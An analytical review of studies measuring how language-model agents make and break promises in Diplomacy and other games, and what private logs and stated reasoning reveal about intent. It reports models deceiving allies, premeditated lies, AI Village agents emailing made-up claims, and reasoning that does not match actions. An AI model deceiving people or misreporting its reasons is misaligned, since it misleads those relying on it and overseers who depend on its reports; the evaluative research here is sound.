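In an invented example from the fall 1901 turn, France has an army in Burgundy, an army in Spain and a fleet in the Mid-Atlantic, and sends four messages. The finder might return the following, with explanations omitted.

| France's message | Type | Specificity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Germany: "I will support your fleet from Holland into Belgium." | Support | Specific | 0.95 |
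| To Italy: "If you stay out of Piedmont, my army will stay in Spain." | Defensive | Conditional | 0.85 |
| To England: "Let's keep the Channel empty this turn." | Neutrality | General | 0.70 |
| To Russia: "Good luck against the Turks!" | No promise | None | 0.95 |

France then orders the army in Burgundy to move to Belgium, the fleet to move to Portugal and the army in Spain to hold. Germany's fleet also tries to enter Belgium, so neither unit gets in.

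For the promise to Germany, the checker would return "kept: false". It would probably give "opportunistic" as the motive, a confidence of about 0.9, and the explanation that France itself moved to Belgium instead of supporting Germany. It would label the other two promises as kept.

Now suppose France meant to give the support but wrote the order incorrectly, so the harness replaced it with a hold. The checker would again return "kept: false", though perhaps with "chaotic" as the motive. Germany's fleet would enter Belgium unopposed, but the betrayal rate would be the same as when France tried to take Belgium for itself.

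If the finder returns several possible promises, Duffy and colleagues count only the one with the highest confidence. Their description doesn't specify whether they choose one promise per message, per recipient or per phase, and France's rate for the turn depends on this choice. If they choose one per phase, only the promise to Germany counts, and France has broken 100% of its promises this turn. If they choose one per message, France has broken one promise in three.

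The published percentages point away from one per phase. Mistral Small broke 78.1% of its offensive promises, and the smallest number of promises that can produce this figure is 32, of which it broke 25. Offensive promises made up only 5.4% of the total, so it must have made nearly 600 promises in eight games, or more than 70 per game. A game that runs from 1901 to 1925 has only 50 phases with movement orders. (This assumes that 78.1% is a share of all the promises in the eight games. If it is an average of separate rates for each game, the argument fails.)

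Recording only one promise per message can miss broken promises. If France writes "I'll support you into Belgium and I won't touch Munich", the finder returns a single record. France can then give the support and attack Munich without being marked as having broken a promise.

### Results for four models

Duffy and colleagues ran the judges on eight games for each of four models from 2025: Kimi K2, Mistral Small, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. The tracked model always played France, mostly against small models. Fixing the country reduces the variation between games, but the results don't cover other countries, such as Austria, which has more neighbours to fear and to make promises to.

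Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises on average (35.2%), and Kimi K2 broke the largest (51.2%). Kimi K2 was also the most consistent of the four models from game to game. Each cell in the table gives the share of a model's promises of that type that it broke, followed in brackets by the share of all its promises that were of that type.

| Model | Defensive | Neutrality | Offensive | Support |
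|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

Multiplying out the rows gives overall rates of about 44% for Qwen3 and 46% for Mistral Small. With only eight games per model, a two-point gap is weak evidence that the models differ.

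The overall rates also depend heavily on the kinds of promise a model makes. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were offensive, a type that all four models usually break. If every model had made the same mix of promises as Qwen3 but broken each type at its own actual rate, Kimi K2 and Mistral Small would each have broken 47% of their promises, Qwen3 44%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34%. Kimi K2 therefore has the highest overall rate because of the kinds of promise it made. Gemini 2.5 Flash still has the lowest rate after this adjustment because it broke every type of promise less often than the other three models.

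Duffy and colleagues find no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it breaks promises. They support this by calling Gemini 2.5 Flash the larger model and Kimi K2 the smaller one, although their list puts both in the medium group. They could hardly have found a clear relationship with only four models.

Duffy and colleagues put more weight on how the rates differ by type of promise. All four models broke roughly 60% to 78% of their offensive and support promises, but only 10% to 30% of their promises of neutrality. They take this to suggest that the models partly understand strategic cost. On this reading, a model readily promises neutrality because that promise is easy to keep, and it breaks the promises that would most limit its freedom to move.

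This is possible, but the table divides just as neatly into promises to act and promises not to act, and a passive player would produce the same pattern, as explained above. A support order for another player's unit is also among the hardest orders to write correctly, which could also explain the last column.

Distance also affects whether a player can break a promise. France can hardly attack Turkey in 1902, so if it promises Turkey neutrality, it will keep that promise whatever it plans. Duffy and colleagues report that models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, and suggest this is because neighbours are natural early allies who later become competitors. That may be true, but neighbours are also the only players France can attack.

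Passivity can't explain everything, though. The stronger models held less often, and Kimi K2, one of the two best players in the main benchmark, still broke 62% of its offensive promises. It also broke half of its defensive ones, which a model usually keeps by leaving a unit where it is. To test directly whether models break promises because keeping them would hurt their position, someone would have to compare promises of the same type that differ in how much a model gives up by keeping them. This explanation would be a good one if a model kept its promise to stay out of a province it had no use for but broke the same promise when the province was an undefended supply centre, and a poor one if it kept both equally often.

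Kimi K2's rate may also be specific to weak opponents. In another game, Kimi K2 played Turkey against a Russia controlled by o3, a stronger OpenAI model. It gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, even though it could have defended itself, and Russia then took Ankara. After Russia eliminated it, Kimi K2 accepted defeat graciously and passed on intelligence about the other players. This is only one game, but Kimi K2 behaved very differently in it than when it played France and invaded Italy.

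### Attempts to do better

Duffy and colleagues ran only a small agreement check on their judges, and neither of their prompts contains a worked example. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, tested the effect of examples in a related task. They had three small language models label 128 messages from human games for eight tactics, such as apologies, compliments and reasoning, and compared the labels with those of three experts. Adding definitions and decision rules to the prompt brought the labels closer to the experts', and adding examples helped most. The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. If the same is true of promises, adding a few labelled messages could be an easy way to get the finder to treat an unanswered "Let's" as only a proposal. Li and colleagues didn't compare any messages with orders, however.

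*SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of planning and negotiation tests, used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Claude labelled 1,864 Diplomacy messages, and people who relabelled a sample agreed with it more than 90% of the time. One of its tasks was to decide whether a message matched the negotiation strategy the sending model had stated. All the models scored at least 98% on this measure.

Next to breaking rates of 35% to 51%, this looks like a contradiction, but the two judges compared different things. A model can state that it will court Germany, write Germany a warm letter promising peace and then march into Munich. It would score perfectly in *SPIN-Bench* and break its promise in Duffy and colleagues' count. (The models were different too, so the gap between the two numbers has no precise meaning.)

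*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) improves on the pipeline more directly, in a simpler game. Two agents share a limited stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects, for example one that turns three wood and two stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than there is, neither gets anything.

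Yao and colleagues ran 720 games of four rounds with all pairings of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. A language-model judge then compared the conversations with the final purchases, using categories that the researchers had settled on with the help of human review. One category covers agents that abandon an agreement, and another covers agents that never had the same agreement in mind. Duffy and colleagues' checker has no category for misunderstandings, so it counts one between two well-meaning players as a broken promise if the promised order is missing.

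The setting also removes some other explanations. Purchases are plain numbers, so the judge doesn't need to know who owns which territory, as it would in Diplomacy. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information, so a failure is less likely to come from misunderstanding the game. An agent also has less reason than a Diplomacy player to break an agreement on purpose, because a clash leaves both sides with nothing.

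The agents still asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds, and in 24.7% where their goals conflicted most. Some did so because they stuck to early proposals or lost track of their earlier commitments. Talking helped. Where goals conflicted most, agents avoided a clash in 69.5% of rounds, compared with 21.8% when they couldn't talk. These figures measure coordination rather than how often agents broke promises, so they can't be compared with the 35% to 51% from Diplomacy. But they do show that language models with little to gain from betrayal can still fail to carry out a joint plan.

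Nobody seems to have applied these improvements to full games of Diplomacy yet. *When Agents Lie* (2026) removes the need for both judges by having each agent state its private plan, its public announcement and its action separately.

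## What can an agent's private log show about its intent?

Few games have a separate planning stage like the one in *When Agents Lie*, but many harnesses have their agents keep a private log. Researchers quote these logs as evidence that an agent meant to deceive. The strength of this evidence depends on when the agent wrote the entry and whether agents act for the reasons they write down.

### When the agent writes the entry

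In the Sweden example, Germany agrees to send its fleet to Sweden, then orders it to Norway instead. If Germany's private log lists Norway as the target, what we can conclude depends on when in the turn Germany wrote that entry.

| Kind of entry | When Germany writes it | What "Norway" would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before any talking | Germany wanted Norway at first, but may have changed its mind before promising Sweden |
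| Plan or truth label | Together with the promise | The promise was insincere |
| Diary entry | After the last message | Germany had decided to break the promise by the end of the talks |
| Reasoning | Together with the orders | Germany attacked Norway on purpose |
| Summary | After the results | Little that we didn't already know from the orders |

Only a log entry written before the promise, or at the same time, can show that Germany was insincere when it promised. The truth labels in Peskov and colleagues' study are entries of this kind.

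Later entries by a language model have another weakness. A person who writes "I never meant to go to Sweden" may be remembering, but a language model normally starts each reply with only the text that the harness puts in its prompt. Unless it recorded its intention at the time, anything it later writes about that intention is a guess based on the messages and moves.

The order of the text within a reply also affects what a log can show about intent. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each agent chooses each period to attack or do nothing. The prompt asks for an action, a message and private reasoning, in that order. Language models write from beginning to end, so an agent that follows this order picks its action before writing its explanation. A model that also thinks out of sight may have had reasons beforehand, but the explanation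 in the log still comes after the choice. The harness then shows each agent its own past explanations in later periods, so a justification written after one choice can influence later choices.

The order prompt in Duffy and colleagues' harness has the agent write its reasoning before its orders, so the reasoning can influence the orders. But the agent writes this reasoning after making any earlier promise, so it can't show whether that promise was sincere.

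### The diary in AI Diplomacy

The diaries in AI Diplomacy serve mainly as memory. Duffy explains that the team asked what people keep in mind while playing and gave the models diaries and relationship scores to match. The system then summarized the diaries, and the models could read the summaries before deciding what to do. Duffy also shows diary entries in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, as France, and o3, as Italy, plot to betray each other.

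After a round of messages, one of the prompts that Duffy and colleagues print requires the model to summarise what the players agreed and state its intentions for the phase. These must include the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". The model also updates its goals and its view of each player, on a scale from enemy to ally. It is told that it won't see the full negotiations when it writes its orders, so it must pass on anything important to its "future self".

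Suppose Germany answers that it agreed to go to Sweden but will attack Norway, and then does so. We can rule out both a notation error and a misunderstanding of the agreement. If Germany answers that it will go to Sweden but then orders an attack on Norway, it either changed its mind or made a mistake, and the reasoning it gave with the orders may show which.

The labels "intentional lie" for the first case and "unintentional lie" for the second fit badly. Under the traditional definition of lying, every lie is intentional. The "unintentional" group would also put a Germany that made an honest promise but later chose to grab an undefended Norway together with a Germany that wrote the wrong province by accident.

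The "intentional" label can also be wrong. All players send their messages at the same time in each round, so Germany may make its last promise to England before seeing Russia's warning that England is about to attack. Germany then reads the warning, decides to take Norway, and writes this in its diary. The entry would look the same if Germany had been lying from the start.

Several rounds of negotiation allow a better test. Duffy and colleagues report that the models write these summaries between rounds. If Germany notes after the first round that it won't go to Sweden, then promises again in the second round to go there, the second promise was insincere unless a message in that round changed its plan first. A researcher has to match each entry with the messages just before and after it, because one label per phase would lose the order of events.

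The answer about fulfilling promises also comes as free text, in a single field that covers every agreement of the phase. A model with many units and six people to talk to may simply not mention a given promise, and we can't read anything into that. An omission could even cause a broken promise. If the model relies on its summary when it writes its orders, and the summary leaves out the agreement about Sweden, it may send the fleet elsewhere without any wish to cheat. (The context that Duffy and colleagues print for the order stage has a slot for the round's messages, so the model may not depend entirely on its summary.)

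*Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), an automatically generated report on one AI Diplomacy game, lists 84 betrayals but doesn't sort them by intent. For the main ones, it sets the promise beside the order and describes the damage. In the fall of 1908, Italy, played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repeatedly promised that its army in Rumania would support a German attack on Warsaw. Italy ordered the army to hold instead, and the attack failed. A year later, Italy made the same promise, confirmed it several times, and held again.

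Two identical breaches look suspicious, and the report suggests that Italy was keeping its options open. But a passive model would also have held, as would one that failed to write a valid order. Italy's diary entries for those two turns would help decide between these explanations. Italy's conquest of Austria, one of the report's highest-scoring betrayals, has a more basic problem. The report cites no explicit promise and infers an alliance from a reference to an "erstwhile Habsburg ally".

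### Kimi K2 before its attack on Italy

Duffy and colleagues quote a diary for their main example of betrayal. Kimi K2, playing France, invaded Italy in the spring of 1908 after Italy had met all of France's demands in 1906. Kimi K2 wrote that its army in Tuscany was in position to threaten Italy, that moving the army to Rome "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion", and that a fleet in the Tyrrhenian Sea could support the move.

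This is good evidence that France chose to attack, rather than making a slip of notation, and that it expected to gain from attacking. Duffy and colleagues also conclude that Kimi K2 treats agreements with weaker opponents as temporary conveniences. But the lines they quote don't mention the agreement, so they fit several accounts of how France came to attack.

France may have offered to move its army to Tuscany in 1906 because it already planned to attack from there. It may have meant to keep the peace and changed its mind in 1908. It may have considered the deal finished, since it had moved the army as promised and had offered only to "discuss" a demilitarised zone. Or it may have lost track of the deal, because the harness gives a model only the recent entries from its diary and the agreement had been made three sets of movement orders earlier.

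The map offers some support for the first history. Tuscany borders Rome, and the deal put a French army on Italian soil while Italy pulled back from the north. But anyone could infer this without the diary. A diary entry from the fall of 1906 in which France planned to attack once Italy had complied would be much stronger evidence. An entry from 1908 that mentioned the agreement and dismissed it would show that France knowingly broke its word, but not that it had been insincere two years earlier.

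### Cicero's logged intents

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, define the "intent" of a message as the actions that the sender and recipient will most likely take if nobody says anything more. Cicero computes this intent as a variable before it writes, so researchers don't have to rely on the program's description of what it means to do.

Cicero's planning module predicts what all the players will do and picks the best orders for Cicero. It then considers which orders the player Cicero is talking to is likely to accept, and picks the set that is best for Cicero. The language model receives both sets of orders and writes a message to fit them. Cicero recomputes this intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its own orders from the latest version.

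The log can therefore show what Cicero would have done if the talking had stopped at any given message. Let $Z_t$ be the orders that Cicero plans for its own units when it sends message $t$. The parser could only report that a promised action $p$ was missing from the final orders $O$. With the logged intents we can split these cases in two:

$$p \notin Z_t \quad \text{(the promise didn't match the plan when Cicero made it)}$$

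$$p \in Z_t,\; p \notin O \quad \text{(the promise matched the plan, which changed later)}$$

A diary entry doesn't allow such a clean split, because Duffy and colleagues' harness doesn't require a model's orders to follow from the intention it wrote down.

Even for Cicero, a mismatch between promise and plan may be a mistake rather than a lie, because its language model sometimes fails to write what the plan requires. Experts checked its unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 92.86% of them (all but nine) consistent with the plan, compared with 83.33% for a version without access to the intents. Cicero also filters its messages, partly to avoid revealing information that the recipient could exploit, such as where it plans to attack. It can therefore mislead a neighbour by staying quiet, which comparing messages with intents wouldn't detect.

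The log also leaves a gap for promises about later turns, because Cicero's planning module chooses only the current turn's orders. For future turns, a model that imitates human players supplies the intent. If Cicero promises England support next spring, the promise reflects what a person might plan in its position, and the planner may never have evaluated it. It seems wrong to call such a promise either sincere or insincere.

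These details matter for an old dispute about whether Cicero deceived deliberately. *We need to talk about Cicero* reports that a member of Cicero's team implied it couldn't. In 2023, a survey by Park and colleagues then alleged, from the game transcripts, that it had lied, betrayed allies and engaged in "premeditated deception". Cicero's intents at the moment of each promise could settle the dispute, at least for promises about the current turn, but messages and moves alone can't.

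Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero on human games that had no log of the players' intentions, so they had to infer them. They couldn't use the players' final orders, because a player might have lied or changed plans after writing a message. Instead, they trained a model to predict orders from conversations in which an automatic lie detector had judged the player truthful. They then showed this model each conversation only up to the message they wanted to interpret, with an invented agreement added at the end. On a small test set, the predicted orders matched the content of the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. This method recovers what a message proposes, as if its sender were honest, but not a liar's real plan, because only the liar could have recorded that.

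### A private channel in another game

In 1950 John Nash and three other game theorists designed a four-player game called So Long Sucker, in which nobody can win without betraying an ally. *So Long Sucker*, an online account of an experiment from January 2026, describes 162 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, in which the models made 15,736 decisions. The models could talk in public and use a "think" tool whose contents the other players never saw.

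The account reports 107 lies, which it defines as cases where a model's private thoughts contradict its public statements. In its example, a model privately plans to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, but tells Yellow that they should work together and can both win. If the model wrote the plan before the message, the plan can show that the message was insincere, and it is stronger evidence than anything in the published lines from Kimi K2's Diplomacy diary.

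The account doesn't define a contradiction more precisely, and a mismatch could also come from confusion. A reader who played against the default models found that Kimi K2 kept inventing facts about who held what, and the experimenter agreed that it had trouble keeping track of the game. The account also reports how often Gemini used certain phrases, such as "As promised" (45 times) and "You're hallucinating" (36 times). These counts are weak evidence by themselves, since a player who keeps a promise can also say "As promised".

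We also can't turn the figure of 107 into a rate of lying without knowing how often a model wrote both a private thought and a public statement. GPT-OSS never used the tool in 146 games, so it had no recorded private thoughts to contradict, and its count would be zero however much it lied.

An empty private log shows only that GPT-OSS didn't use the tool that writes to it. The model may have kept track of the truth without writing anything down, or done its thinking somewhere the tool didn't record. The account therefore goes beyond the evidence when it describes GPT-OSS as "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking without caring what is true.

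Gemini's conduct shows why a private log is still useful. It often offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them, then declared the bank closed. According to the account, Gemini often avoided saying anything technically false, so its public messages might not reveal a lie, but a private note that it planned to keep the chips would. In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, none of them mentioned the bank and they used a scheme for taking fair turns instead, so a log from those games would give quite a different impression of the model.

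Agents outside such games seem to state an intention to lie less often. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers 16 models run for dozens to hundreds of hours each in AI Village, a long-running experiment with language-model agents. The AI Village team noticed no case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so, but it saw many self-serving falsehoods. In two weeks, its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or made-up claims. The lack of a stated intention doesn't show whether the agents believed what they wrote or misled people without putting the intention into words.

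### Do agents act for the reasons they give?

So far we have taken the logs at face value. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested that assumption in poker by checking separately whether an agent carries out the decision it states and whether that decision follows from the reasoning it gives.

For the first question, Wang had the agents end their reasoning with a labelled decision, such as "call" or "raise", before submitting the action. The agents almost always did what they had just written. The action differed from the decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

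Wang then ignored the labels and had a simple program look for the decision in the free text. The apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, because the program often picked up an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected. AI Diplomacy diaries also record intentions as free text, so a crude program that compared them with the orders could produce many false contradictions in the same way. It would be safer to have the model list each promise with a plain yes or no beside it.

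To answer the second question, Wang had agents estimate their equity $E$ (roughly, their chance of winning the hand) and the pot odds

$$P = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of calling}}$$

The agents also had to restate a rule: fold if equity $E$ is below pot odds $P$, raise if $E > P + 0.05$, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, but it called, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength".

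Haiku misapplied its rule like this in 218 of the 1,928 decisions it set out in full, or 11.3%. In all but one of these, it was more cautious than the rule allowed. Bad arithmetic would produce errors in both directions, so something other than the stated rule, probably a general caution, influenced its choices. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell by about half. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions, so how often this happens depends a lot on the model.

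In Diplomacy, this suggests trusting a stated plan more than the reasons given for it. If the agent playing Germany writes in its diary that it will attack Norway because England is about to betray it, we can expect the attack, but we should be less sure that fear of England caused it. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether an agent broke a promise out of self-defence or greed, because the agent might write that it acted in self-defence in either case.

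Wang's low mismatch rates probably won't carry over to Diplomacy unchanged. The poker agents wrote the decision and the action in the same reply. A Diplomacy model writes its diary in one reply and its orders in another, and it has many units to keep track of. Duffy and colleagues have published their game data, so someone could check how often the intentions in the diaries match the orders.

Earlier experiments also give reasons to doubt a model's stated reasoning. As Wang recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a misleading feature of a question can sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes to see what happened to the answer. If a model gives the same answer after someone removes a step, that step probably wasn't needed. A researcher could run the same test on a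 diary by deleting Kimi K2's lines about Rome, asking for its orders again, and checking whether it still attacks.

More recent work looks inside the models. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to read the hidden fact from the language model's internal activity, and compared the result with the answer the model gave when they asked it directly. The probes were more accurate in four of five tasks. (In the fifth, guessing a secret word, the researchers had to use a different kind of probe.)

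So a model can contain better information about the game than it reports, which is another reason not to conclude much from GPT-OSS's empty log. But a model may not act on the information a probe finds in it. These probes looked for facts about the game, and the same method may not find an intention to break a promise.

### Asking about a promise may change what happens to it

Sobotka and colleagues also found that beliefs written into the prompt influenced a model's actions more than beliefs it held only internally. This makes a diary hard to use as a neutral record, because when a harness asks a model whether it intends to keep its promises, the answer goes into later prompts and may affect the orders.

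The question could make a model more likely to keep an agreement, either by reminding it of the agreement or by having it first write down that it intends to comply. It could also make betrayal more likely, by presenting betrayal as a normal option to a model that might not otherwise have considered it. Prompt wording can have large effects in this game. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to encourage attacks, Mistral Small's share of hold orders fell by more than half, to 24.1%.

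Duffy and colleagues' harness could be used to test whether the diary affects what the models do. Its Critical State Analysis replays a single phase of a game many times while changing one thing. A researcher could pick a turn with a tempting chance to break a promise and replay it with the question about fulfilling agreements, with a neutral request for a plan, and with no diary at all. If the models broke their promises equally often in all three versions, we could be more confident that the diary only records what they were going to do anyway. Duffy and colleagues say an experiment with 120 replays costs less than $10.

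## What do games with separate planning, announcing and acting stages show?

A Diplomacy diary may not mention the promise a researcher wants to check, and someone still has to interpret both the diary and the messages. A much simpler game can avoid both problems by giving an agent only two possible actions and requiring it to name one privately, announce one publicly and then take one. A program can then compare all three without interpreting any prose.

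### When the action comes first

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, put the action before the announcement and included no private planning stage. A language model chooses A or B, then writes a message to another player, who chooses last. In their example, the model chooses A and then writes "I've decided to choose B." Because the model has already acted when it writes the message, a later change of mind can't explain the mismatch. The message is a false report of what the model just did, so it is closer to a lie than to a broken promise.

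The messages were free text, but they were easy to classify because there were only two actions. A person and GPT-4o mini each sorted all 12,960 messages into "A", "B" or "unknown". They disagreed on 846, which went to a second person.

Taylor and Bergen ran 18 models 144 times each in a competitive game, where a player can gain by misleading the other. They then removed this incentive in two ways. When every outcome was worth nothing, 11 models misreported their choice significantly less often, though after a correction for running several tests, an effect of the payoffs remained in only four. When the other player had already chosen, so the message could not influence them, 11 models also misreported less. Simple mistakes should be about as common whether or not a message can influence anyone, so they can't explain this difference. A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced misreporting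 in eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misreporting entirely, but Llama 3 70B still did it often.

This is good evidence that models misreport more when it helps them, but it can't show how often they break promises. To measure that, we need agents to announce what they will do before they act, and to judge whether they were sincere, we also need to know their plans. *When Agents Lie* includes both the plans and the announcements made before acting.

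### Four patterns

In that study, five agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first privately states the action it intends to take, what it will announce, and how it might react to the others. The agents then make their announcements in turn, and each sees the earlier ones. Finally, each agent sees all the announcements and its own plan, and privately chooses an action, which doesn't have to match what it announced. After the round, the agents learn what everyone did and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They see their own ratings when they plan the next round.

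An agent is "fully honest" if its plan, announcement and action all match. If it announces what it planned and then does something else, the researchers call this "impulsive deviation". If it announces something different from its plan and then doesn't do what it announced, they call this "premeditated deception". If it announces something different from its plan but then does what it announced, they call this "intended deceptive".

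The premeditation rate is the share of all broken announcements that already differed from the plan:

$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\text{number of rounds with } a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}} \text{ and } a^{\text{pub}} \neq a^{\text{plan}}}{\text{number of rounds with } a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}}}$$

Here $a^{\text{plan}}$, $a^{\text{pub}}$ and $a^{\text{act}}$ are the planned, announced and final actions. In Tragedy of the Commons, one of the games, five fishers each catch between 0 and 5 fish. If the total exceeds 15, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The ten rounds below are an invented example for one fisher.

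| Round | Plan | Announcement | Catch | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fully honest |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fully honest |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | Premeditated |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | Premeditated |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Intended deceptive |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Impulsive |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Impulsive |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Premeditated |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Unclear |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fully honest |

The fisher broke its announcement in six rounds (3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9). In round 9 it planned to catch five fish, announced three and caught four, perhaps because the others had announced so much that a fifth fish might have destroyed the lake. Under the formula, this round counts as premeditated because the announcement differed from both the plan and the action, so the rate is 4/6, or 67%. But in the text beside the formula, the researchers exclude such cases because the plan didn't predict the action,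 which makes the rate 3/6, or 50%.

The two rules can give different results only in the three games where agents choose a number from 0 to 5. When there are only two possible actions, if the plan and the action both differ from the announcement, they must match each other. The published results don't show which rule the researchers applied, because the four patterns add up to 100% under either one.

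The formula is the better rule for judging whether the promise was sincere. The fisher announced three while planning to take five, so its promise was insincere whether it ended up with four or five. Its promise in round 5 was also insincere, but neither rule counts that round because the fisher kept its word.

An agent's announcement can also differ from its plan without any intent to deceive. Each agent plans before hearing anyone else, so the last to speak may hear four announcements, change its mind and honestly announce something new. If it then does what it announced, the researchers describe it as having planned to lie. Claude Opus 4.6 showed this pattern in 22% of its rounds in one game, and some of those may have been honest changes of plan. Asking each agent for a second private plan just before it announces would distinguish these from planned lies.

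### How often the agents broke their announcements

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in groups of five copies of one model and in mixed groups. They ran each of the 126 combinations of game and group 20 times, with ten rounds per run, for a total of about 126,000 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). The table covers the single-model groups. Each cell gives the share of announcements that the agents broke, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

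| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| El Farol Bar: go out or stay home, and going is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must volunteer or all may lose | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |
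| Tragedy of the Commons: catch 0–5 fish from a shared lake | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) |
| Public Goods: put 0–5 tokens into a pool that grows and is shared | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
| Weakest Link: choose effort from 0 to 5, with a reward set by the lowest | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% (none broken) | 25.0% (75.2%) |

No model has a single breaking rate. Llama broke the fewest announcements of the three in Tragedy of the Commons and the most in all five of the other games. Taking all 18 cells together, the agents broke about 49% of their announcements, and about 79% of those breaches were premeditated. The premeditation rate was above 90% in all four cells where the agents broke more than 80% of their announcements, but below 50% in four others. (The introduction to *When Agents Lie* gives at least 96% for GPT-5.2 in El Farol Bar, but the detailed results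 give 32%.)

GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma is the clearest exception. A volunteer gets nothing, and everyone else gets 1 if at least one player volunteers. If nobody does, everyone loses 5. According to *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes these experiments, GPT-5.2 sincerely announces that it will volunteer, then decides that it isn't needed after seeing that others have offered too. It broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and about a third in later rounds. But the others may reason the same way, leaving no volunteers. The average payoff was −0.73, which means nobody volunteered in between 15% and 26% of rounds.

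### Breaking an announcement without betraying anyone

In Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment but only 1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so each diner scores higher by ordering it, whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each ends up with 2 points, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish.

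GPT-5.2 and Llama have almost the same breaking rate in this game, and nearly all of their breaches are premeditated. Yet they do opposite things. The GPT-5.2 agents announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one, and each earns exactly 2. The Llama agents announce the expensive dish and order the cheap one, and earn 2.99 on average. (Shi's thesis describes Llama's behaviour the other way round, but five agents who did that would earn only 2 each.)

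When a Llama agent breaks its word in this way, it saves each of its companions 1.20. It planned to break its promise, but it has not betrayed anyone. The agents still rated each other only 1.07 for trust on average, on a scale where 1 means "will definitely defect/lie".

Llama's other extreme result, 98.6% in El Farol Bar, looks similar. An agent that goes to the bar earns 10 points if fewer than half the agents go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home earns nothing. The Llama agents averaged 0.01 points, so they must nearly always have announced that they would go and then stayed home. They may have wanted to keep the others away, but any agent that ignored the announcements and went alone would have earned 10 points.

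A falling breaking rate can be just as misleading. In Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second. They became more honest because they stopped announcing the cheap dish, but they were no more cooperative. They kept ordering the expensive dish, so their payoff stayed at 2.

In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both went from breaking nearly all their announcements to breaking fewer than one in ten. Judged by the breaking rate alone, they improved equally, but by the last round Claude was contributing about two of its five tokens on average and GPT-5.2 almost none. These contributions can be calculated from the payoffs, since each token put into the pool raises the group's average payoff by a tenth of a point.

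In the mixed groups, by contrast, some agents did lose. A single Llama agent playing Diner's Dilemma with four copies of GPT-5.2 earned 0.82 points per round when it announced first, while they earned 2.37 each. With four copies of Claude, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The researchers' explanation is that Llama trusts the others when they announce the cheap dish and orders it too, while they order the expensive one.

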